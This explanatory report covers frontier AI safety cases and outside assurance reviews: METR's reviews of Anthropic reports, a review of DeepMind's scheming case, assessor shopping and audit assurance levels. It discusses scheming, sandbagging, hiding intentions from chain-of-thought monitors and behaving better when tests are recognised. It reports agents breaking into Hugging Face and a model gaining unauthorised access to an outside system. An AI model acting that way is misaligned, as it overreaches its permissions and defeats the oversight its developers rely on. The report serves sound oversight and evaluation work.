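# Independent assurance opinions on AI safety cases and the incentive to shop for favourable assessors

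## Safety cases, assurance and the parties involved

A safety case is an organised written argument, backed by test results and other evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. The company that builds the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have worked this way for decades. More recently, the companies that train the most capable AI models, called "frontier" models, have begun to adopt the practice. Outside organisations have begun to examine what these companies write and to publish assurance opinions on it. An assurance opinion states whether the assessor thinks the evidence supports the developer's claim, what the assessment covered, and how confident the assessor is in that view.

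### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments explain why the objectives hold, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case is valid. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe enough. A list of good practices is not sufficient, because a developer can follow them all and still produce a dangerous system.

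"Safe enough" implies that somebody has decided how much risk to tolerate. So does "acceptably safe", the phrase Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Buhl and colleagues give a number for the tolerable risk in a worked sketch, where they claim that a hypothetical trillion-parameter model, available online to anyone with a free account, has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

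The argument for that claim is an "inability argument", meaning that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried. It has three steps. First, any route to such a disaster requires at least one ability from a list of red lines, which might include breaking into well-defended networks unaided. Second, the model has none of these abilities. Third, it will not acquire any of them while the safety case is in force.

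Each step needs its own evidence. To support the list of red lines, the developer would offer a report on how it identified the risks, along with the results of consulting experts. To show that the model lacks the relevant abilities, it would offer test results, the scripts that produced them and a report from outside "red-teamers", people who try to make the model misbehave. A forecast would cover the period after release, when users find better ways to prompt the model and connect it to tools. The sketch allows a margin for a year of such improvements and for some further training. Once improvements exceed this margin, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

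Test results alone cannot support the claim, because a rate of one in ten million is too low to demonstrate directly. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if no accidents occur in n years, the yearly accident rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Demonstrating the claimed rate this way would therefore take about 30 million years of accident-free operation. The developer also has to rely on reasoning, which can be wrong even if every test result is accurate. For example, the claim could be false because the experts left one ability off the list of red lines.

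In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sketched safety cases for AI. They thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and asked instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that ends in an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. They expected that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

### Why other industries write them

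Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had traditionally meant following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. A reactor or railway can fail in a way that no rule-writer foresaw, even when every valve or signal meets its specification. A safety case makes the party that knows the system best responsible for explaining its safety, and leaves that party free to choose its methods. Buhl and colleagues consider this flexibility a main advantage for AI, where any fixed list of required tests would soon go out of date.

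There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, and serious accidents are too rare to provide much. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is very difficult to write and just as difficult to review. Practitioners mostly consider them effective. Their view counts for something, but they may be reluctant to conclude that safety cases don't work, since they write and review them for a living.

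AI adds its own difficulty because a large model's abilities come out of training, and developers find out about them afterwards. A reactor's designers, by contrast, chose its parts and can say what each one does.

### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing a company

People use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely for outside scrutiny of AI, which obscures differences in what someone has checked. These differences show in one detail of the sketch above, where the imagined developer promises that an AI assistant will monitor how customers use the model and flag suspected violations to a member of staff.

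A tester would plant violations and count how many the assistant flags. Suppose it catches 95 in 100. A reviewer of the safety case judges whether that rate is good enough for the claim, considering the harm the five missed violations could cause and whether the planted ones resembled a determined attacker's attempts. An auditor visits the company to check whether the assistant runs on all the traffic, whether anyone reads the flags at night, and whether managers can switch it off before a busy launch.

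Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole company. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They warn against "abstraction errors", meaning wrong conclusions that come from examining one component as if it were the whole. For example, tests of a released product would not reveal that an unreleased model could be stolen, or that a model used only inside the company could cause harm.

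An audit in this sense can include both testing and a review of the developer's argument, so the three activities overlap in practice. Readers still need to know which of them took place, because an argument built on good test results may be wrong, and a sound argument about one model doesn't cover most of the company.

### Who writes, who checks and who relies on the result

Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. A reviewer inside the company can improve the case but gives outsiders little reason to believe it. An outside assessor can give them that reason if it sees enough to judge the case and is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

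The people who rely on an assurance opinion want different things from it. A board has to decide whether to train or release a model, and needs to know the assessor's reservations as much as the verdict. A regulator wants to know whether the company has met a legal requirement. An insurer has to decide whether to cover the risk, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to clarify what insurers may exclude. Members of the public mostly want to know whether they can believe the company.

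The parties also see different amounts of the assessor's findings. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. The public therefore relies most on the assessor's opinion, because it has the least information to check it against.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why it would not be enough for developers to publish the whole safety case. First, many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential, because a full account of a company's defences would help people trying to get past them, and details of training are trade secrets. Second, the material takes expert judgement to interpret. Companies' published material rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

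In a recent example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its models' perplexity scores over time as a contribution to a common yardstick of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text. But the scores come from the company's internal code, and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

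### Where AI practice stands in late 2026

The large developers' policies include outside scrutiny and safety arguments in different forms. Anthropic's policy provides for recurring Risk Reports, with executive approval and external review, according to the essay *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks its models pose. It often has a looser structure than a safety case, but an assessor can review it in much the same way. The same essay describes Google DeepMind's framework as a process that starts with early-warning tests and ends with safety cases and the acceptance of remaining risk.

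OpenAI has separate documents for separate stages of a model's life. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risk assessment, reporting on models and input from external experts, and explains how the company's practices fit new Californian and European rules. The framework's risk assessment applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around human oversight, but as worded it does not cover models still in training.

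The gap began to matter in 2026. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its most direct statement on the subject was that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and conceded that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match when each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI did not say in that passage who would require the documentation.

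Documentation is a lower bar than a safety case, and much of what OpenAI proposed consists of practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several:

- people and AI agents review the training data;
- developers track whether a model recognises that it is under test, and set thresholds that block further progress;
- transcripts of what agents did go into storage that nobody can later edit;
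- a live monitor can alert a person on call and pause the run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. Measures like these, especially the uneditable transcripts, would give a later assessor solid evidence. Someone would still have to argue that the measures together keep the risk low enough.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought the proposals would put the field far ahead of where it is now if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he doubted they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His outline of the guidelines also includes written dissents, audits, and sign-off by OpenAI's own research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist.

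By 18 November the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for work "complementing our safety cases". Apollo will assess four OpenAI claims about subversion, meaning models covertly working against their developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

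These claims concern what a capable model is inclined to do and whether anyone would notice, whereas those in the 2024 sketch rested on what a model was unable to do. Apollo can test the second claim and search records for the third. The fourth is about what would happen in a case that may never have arisen, so Apollo cannot settle it from records alone, and much will depend on its judgement.

OpenAI's leaders have since gone further, proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They leave open how to enforce this and what role governments might play, InfoCom reports.

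### The developer's choice of assessor

OpenAI chose its four assessors itself. There is no sign that it chose badly, and thezvi, who thinks the programme falls short of what the company had promised, calls the partners credible. But readers cannot tell from the four names which organisations OpenAI passed over, or whether any of those would have insisted on terms it was unwilling to accept.

Brundage and colleagues found that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and final output. In financial audits and product tests, too, the company under examination commonly hires the examiner. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit can carry. But a thorough method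 is of limited use if the developer can pick an assessor who is likely to apply it leniently. They therefore also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors.

This difficulty can arise even when everyone is honest. A developer nearing a release date has reason to prefer an assessor that works quickly, accepts a narrow scope and has not caused trouble before, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back knows this. A favourable opinion would persuade a sceptical reader most if it came from an organisation that has been hard on developers in the past, but a developer may have the least reason to give that organisation access.

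## How an assessor examines a safety case

An assessor must check whether the argument in a safety case is coherent and whether its factual claims are true. The AI field has no settled procedure for this. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, still called its review process a pilot in spring 2026. But the published reviews follow roughly the same steps.

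### From scope to opinion

The assessor and the developer first agree which claim the opinion will cover, for which models and uses, and which decision depends on it. This scope limits what readers can conclude from the opinion. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. It does not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, and METR did not review the parts of Anthropic's report that deal with chemical and biological weapons.

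Next the assessor obtains the case and its supporting material. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for a description of the system, the setting in which people will use it, the developer's analysis of how it could cause harm, and the period for which the case is supposed to hold. An unredacted copy also helps, because assessors may be asked to judge the redactions. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate, which they can do only if they know what was redacted.

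The assessor then restates the argument, because a missing step is easy to overlook in a long document. A common layout, known as Claims, Arguments, Evidence, puts the main claim at the top, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the reason why these together support it. Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can be restated briefly. It concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what setting it is running in, to cause severe harm. DeepMind also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. It follows from these two premises that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, so a critic has to attack the premises or the evidence for them.

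Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a step of the argument. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false. For example, a case of someone without unusual stealth causing severe harm under ordinary supervision would count against DeepMind's first premise. Other defeaters remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. If Gemini deliberately did badly on the tests (called sandbagging), its low scores would not be evidence that it lacks the abilities. The assessor tries to list every defeater, and the developer then has to remove each one or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

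An assessor can check the evidence by rerunning a test, reading the raw records or interviewing someone who was involved. An assessor who can do none of these is relying on the developer's word, and should state in the opinion where this is the case. The assessor questions the developer throughout, and an answer can remove an objection or raise a new one.

Near the end of an assessment, the developer usually sees a draft of the review and can point out factual errors. These corrections can turn into negotiation, or the developer may rewrite the case to meet the objections, so that readers never learn what was wrong with it. METR (2026) dealt with this in March by publishing two versions of its review of an Anthropic report, one covering the text of 11 February and the other the text of 3 March, with an appendix on the differences.

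An assessor can answer several questions in its opinion. METR gives separate verdicts on whether the developer supplied enough information, whether its reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. These verdicts can differ, because an assessor may have its own reasons to believe a badly argued conclusion.

### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates two kinds of work that people often lump together as third-party risk assessment. One is generating new facts, for instance by testing a model for dangerous abilities or trying to break into a company's systems. The other is analysing existing evidence, whoever produced it, to work out what it implies about risk. He counts Apollo Research's tests for scheming as fact generation, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as evidence analysis.

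Someone who produces evidence can establish, for example, that a team with two weeks and a certain level of access failed to get a model past a monitor, but not that a better team would also fail. An analyst can establish whether the developer's conclusion follows from the stated facts. If one of those facts is wrong, even a flawless analysis may reach the wrong conclusion.

Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both. The skills are different, and he expects companies themselves to supply most of the facts in any serious risk analysis, which would leave the analyst several steps away from any single test. He thinks it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and other widely cited papers don't separate the two. Some projects do combine them, and he lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under both headings. In that report, METR wrote its own assessment of the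 risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than reviewing a developer's.

METR's work on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and retrain, falls between the two. Before releasing the model, OpenAI retrained it to test whether a malicious user could raise its biological or cyber ability to dangerous levels. METR reviewed the method by reading a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from tests of an earlier model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

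METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17, while the counts in METR's own table add up to eight:

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

Some of the changes improved the evidence itself. OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a biology test, after the earlier version had overstated their performance. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as having "High" capability. OpenAI first answered that it makes this decision holistically. It later said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry,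 but it did not share them. METR still could not say what result would have made OpenAI classify the model differently.

### Assurance 2.0 and the problem of confidence

Barrett and colleagues based their review on Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. Its goal is what they call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Somebody has to decide which doubts are credible, and a reviewer cannot rule out an objection that nobody has thought of. The standard still guides the review, because a reviewer who finds an open doubt has to deal with it and cannot offset it with the stronger parts of the case.

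Under this method, the reviewer first checks whether the claims at each level together establish the one above. Where a step relies on a general "theory", an account of why a certain method establishes a certain kind of claim, the reviewer checks that its conditions hold in this case. It makes little sense to ask how confident anyone should be in the top claim until the argument is sound and the developer has dealt with the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues did not reach that stage with DeepMind's case because too many defeaters were still open.

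A reviewer can weigh individual pieces of evidence earlier, using confirmation theory, by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a low score on a stealth test is three times as likely from a model that lacks the ability as from one that has it. If the odds start even, one low score makes it 75% likely that the model lacks the ability. Five low scores on independent tests would multiply the odds by 243 and make it 99.6% likely. But if the model can recognise all five as tests and does badly on purpose, the five scores may provide little more evidence than one. The final figure therefore depends mostly on a judgement about whether the tests are independent, which the scores do not settle.

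Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem and gave no point estimates in their main text, because the probabilities they would have needed were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right ability. They instead used five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two team members who did the weighing found that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were not directly useful.

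When a safety case expresses confidence in words rather than numbers, the assessor still has to judge whether the supporting claims justify the confidence in the main one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates one kind of hidden misalignment, severe and present across most situations, as "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two of which rate the same misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately strong arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that behaved well whenever it noticed it was being tested could weaken more than one of them at once, and the assessor has to work out how many.

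### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Barrett and colleagues worked from DeepMind's published text. Their only contact with the company was to clarify the main claim before they started and to invite comments on a draft near the end. Six people each worked about a day a week for three months.

The team began by reading the case separately and noting their concerns, which made one person's view less likely to steer the group. They then checked its scope and logic, built their own model of the system, and mapped ways an AI model inside the company could do severe harm. Some members searched for evidence against the claims while others weighed the evidence for them. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments for why the safety case might not justify deployment. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counterbalance authors who want to show that it is safe.

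Several of the gaps the reviewers found resulted from missing definitions. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The case also did not specify what observation would show that it was no longer valid, although developers are working to improve some of the abilities it assumes are absent.

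The reviewers raised a more serious objection to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported it largely by analogy, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders.

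Both events were mistakes, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate action, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Still, CrowdStrike shows that one bad change can pass ordinary controls and do damage on that scale. A scheming model would need to get only one such change accepted, which seems to require less than DeepMind assumed.

The reviewers separated what Gemini did in the tests from what DeepMind inferred from the results. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and still expected the case to hold for the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that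 risk was acceptable.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of the gaps matter less if DeepMind meant it only as research. They praised its clarity and attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field. Their conclusion that Assurance 2.0 helped them find problems deserves some caution, since Bloomfield, who helped create the method, co-wrote the review, and no second team reviewed the same case without Assurance 2.0.

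### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's first review for Anthropic, in 2025, covered "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

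METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes much closer contact than Barrett's team had. METR saw the unredacted draft, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny.

One item concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will then miss them. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

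METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power used for its models had grown.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without spelling them out in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new.

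For the next review, in early 2026, METR asked more than two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that its AI scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had checked these and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

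METR again agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major disagreements. It said that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues.

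In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that an earlier search of about 141,000 had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the set contained an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cyber test. Neither Anthropic nor METR could have considered this incident in March. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, so the incident is not clear evidence of bad goals, and it might not have changed METR's opinion. But METR had given weight to the examples of misbehaviour it knew about, which did not include this one.

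METR's strongest criticism that spring concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave answers suggesting that it might, or already could. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

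In its March review, METR worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five, but accepted that all of them had changed their answers. While reviewing Anthropic's wider February Risk Report, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also saw the questionnaire, whose lowest option was "<50%", so any employee who chose it could have thought the probability was 40%.

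METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It still agreed, because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate a key field of research. This is relevant to Shlegeris's doubts about combining fact generation with analysis, because METR's tests supplied evidence that its analysis had found missing. But if another organisation had run such tests, an analyst could have used those results in the same way.

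Anthropic planned to correct its account of the survey, and METR published an updated review reflecting the expected changes. METR (2026) still recommends its original review, in which it judged the report as first received.

METR's access varied again in the autumn. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. The next project took 11 weeks and included interviews with staff, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Alongside that assessment, METR published its *Review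 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger a response, whereas a company can accept criticism of a survey and carry on much as before.

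thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, headed one item "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which would serve for most of the series. The agreement may simply be correct, as these models may not have been capable of catastrophe. For the same reason, it gives little indication of whether METR's method would expose a model that was.

### What the two degrees of access allowed

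Barrett and colleagues worked mostly from public text, so they could find undefined terms, unsupported premises and conclusions that went further than the tests, but they had little chance of discovering that a factual statement was wrong. They had to reason about both possible meanings of "internal deployment", which DeepMind could have quickly clarified. They note that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material instead of constructing much of it themselves.

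METR could question Anthropic privately, and its questions changed what Anthropic published. Those exchanges revealed the problems with the chain of thought and the survey, which a careful outsider with only the public report would probably have missed. Inside access was less important for some other objections. METR and Barrett's team both doubted that behaviour in tests reveals enough about a model that might recognise the tests or hold back, and Barrett's team reached that view from a published paper.

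Readers can compare DeepMind's case with the review and judge who is right, but they have to take more on trust with METR's reviews. Shlegeris calls turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an accusation and expects to change the term. His test is whether a conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. The Opus 4.6 review relied on such facts only to a limited extent, since METR said that redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions.

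The November assessment relied heavily on evidence that readers cannot see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

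The two kinds of review also covered different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Barrett and colleagues judged whether DeepMind's argument was good enough to support a deployment decision, but did not estimate how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was. METR judged Anthropic's arguments and also gave its own view of the risk. Judged only on the quality of its argument, Anthropic's February report also fell short.

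## What a graded opinion says and how it is used

An assurance opinion has two grades, which readers easily confuse. The assurance level describes how thoroughly the assessor looked, and the conclusion describes what the assessor found. An assessor can spend a year inside a company and conclude that its safeguards are poor, or spend two weeks on a safety case and find nothing wrong with it. A headline such as "Outside review finds risk low" gives the conclusion but not the assurance level.

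AI assessors have not settled on a vocabulary for either grade. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI, borrowing from the established vocabulary of accountants.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes standards for accountants around the world. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on matters other than past financial information, such as whether a company has complied with a law. An accountant working under it gives either "reasonable" or "limited" assurance.

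Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two, though it falls short of certainty. The accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." An error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the information.

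For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The accountant words the opinion negatively, stating that, based on the work performed, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has broken the law. An accountant who had done very little work could truthfully write the same sentence. The report must therefore summarise the work, usually in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would, and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower.

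The safety case sketch described earlier includes an AI assistant that monitors for misuse. For limited assurance, an assessor might ask staff how the assistant works and check whether the quarterly totals of flagged violations look plausible. For reasonable assurance, the assessor would probably plant violations and follow the resulting flags to the person who is supposed to read them.

Limited assurance covers a wide range, from slightly more than a trivial increase in the reader's confidence to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB leaves the accountant to judge where in that range a piece of work should fall, and notes that the level of assurance can't ordinarily be expressed as a number. Two opinions with identical wording can therefore deserve quite different amounts of trust.

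According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the preconditions for both kinds of assurance include suitable criteria to judge the information against and a realistic prospect of obtaining the evidence. Criteria are a problem for AI because no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier developers.

An assessor can instead judge a developer against its own safety framework, the document in which the company sets out how it will manage severe risks. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. A company with an undemanding framework could pass a compliance review at a high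 level of assurance and still release a dangerous model.

### The four conclusions

An "unqualified" or "unmodified" opinion means that the auditor found the company's financial statements acceptable as they stand. The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)* sets out three other opinions that an auditor of financial statements can give. The choice among them depends on whether the auditor found an error or could not get enough evidence to rule one out, and on how much of the statements the error might affect.

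| What went wrong | Effects are material but contained | Effects are material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the financial statements "except for" a particular matter, which the auditor must describe. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects the statements, and in a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. Effects are pervasive if they extend across many parts of the statements, involve a substantial proportion of them, or concern something fundamental to understanding them.

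These categories carry over to safety cases fairly well. If a developer had scored one biology test wrongly and the other evidence held up, a qualified opinion would probably be enough. If the assessor established that the model had recognised nearly all the tests and changed its behaviour, most of the argument might fail, which would justify an adverse opinion. An assessor who suspected this but could not confirm it would have to disclaim an opinion.

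An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on a set of financial statements as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report under the same accounting rules, because it would contradict the overall opinion. The rule also makes it harder for a company to quote only the favourable part.

METR's review of Anthropic's claim about automated research is harder to classify, because METR would have given an unfavourable opinion on Anthropic's argument but a favourable one on the level of risk. Outside financial audits, the IAASB allows separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, each with its own level of assurance. METR's practice of giving several verdicts is similar.

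The IAASB requires accountants to keep recommendations clearly separate from their conclusion. OpenAI's adoption of about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss-120b therefore does not amount to a favourable opinion from METR.

### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. The lowest is called limited assurance, a term from accounting. The highest has no established counterpart in auditing, and the authors took the idea for it from the verification of arms control agreements.

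| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through the interface that software developers use; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with some early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, full safety cases, samples of training and test logs; staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
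| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The authors call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They also attach stricter independence requirements to the higher levels.

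An AAL-1 audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It is likely to miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and it cannot show whether staff do what the documents describe. Auditors at this level mostly rely on what the company tells them. Their conclusions apply to the system they examined and give little information about the rest of the company.

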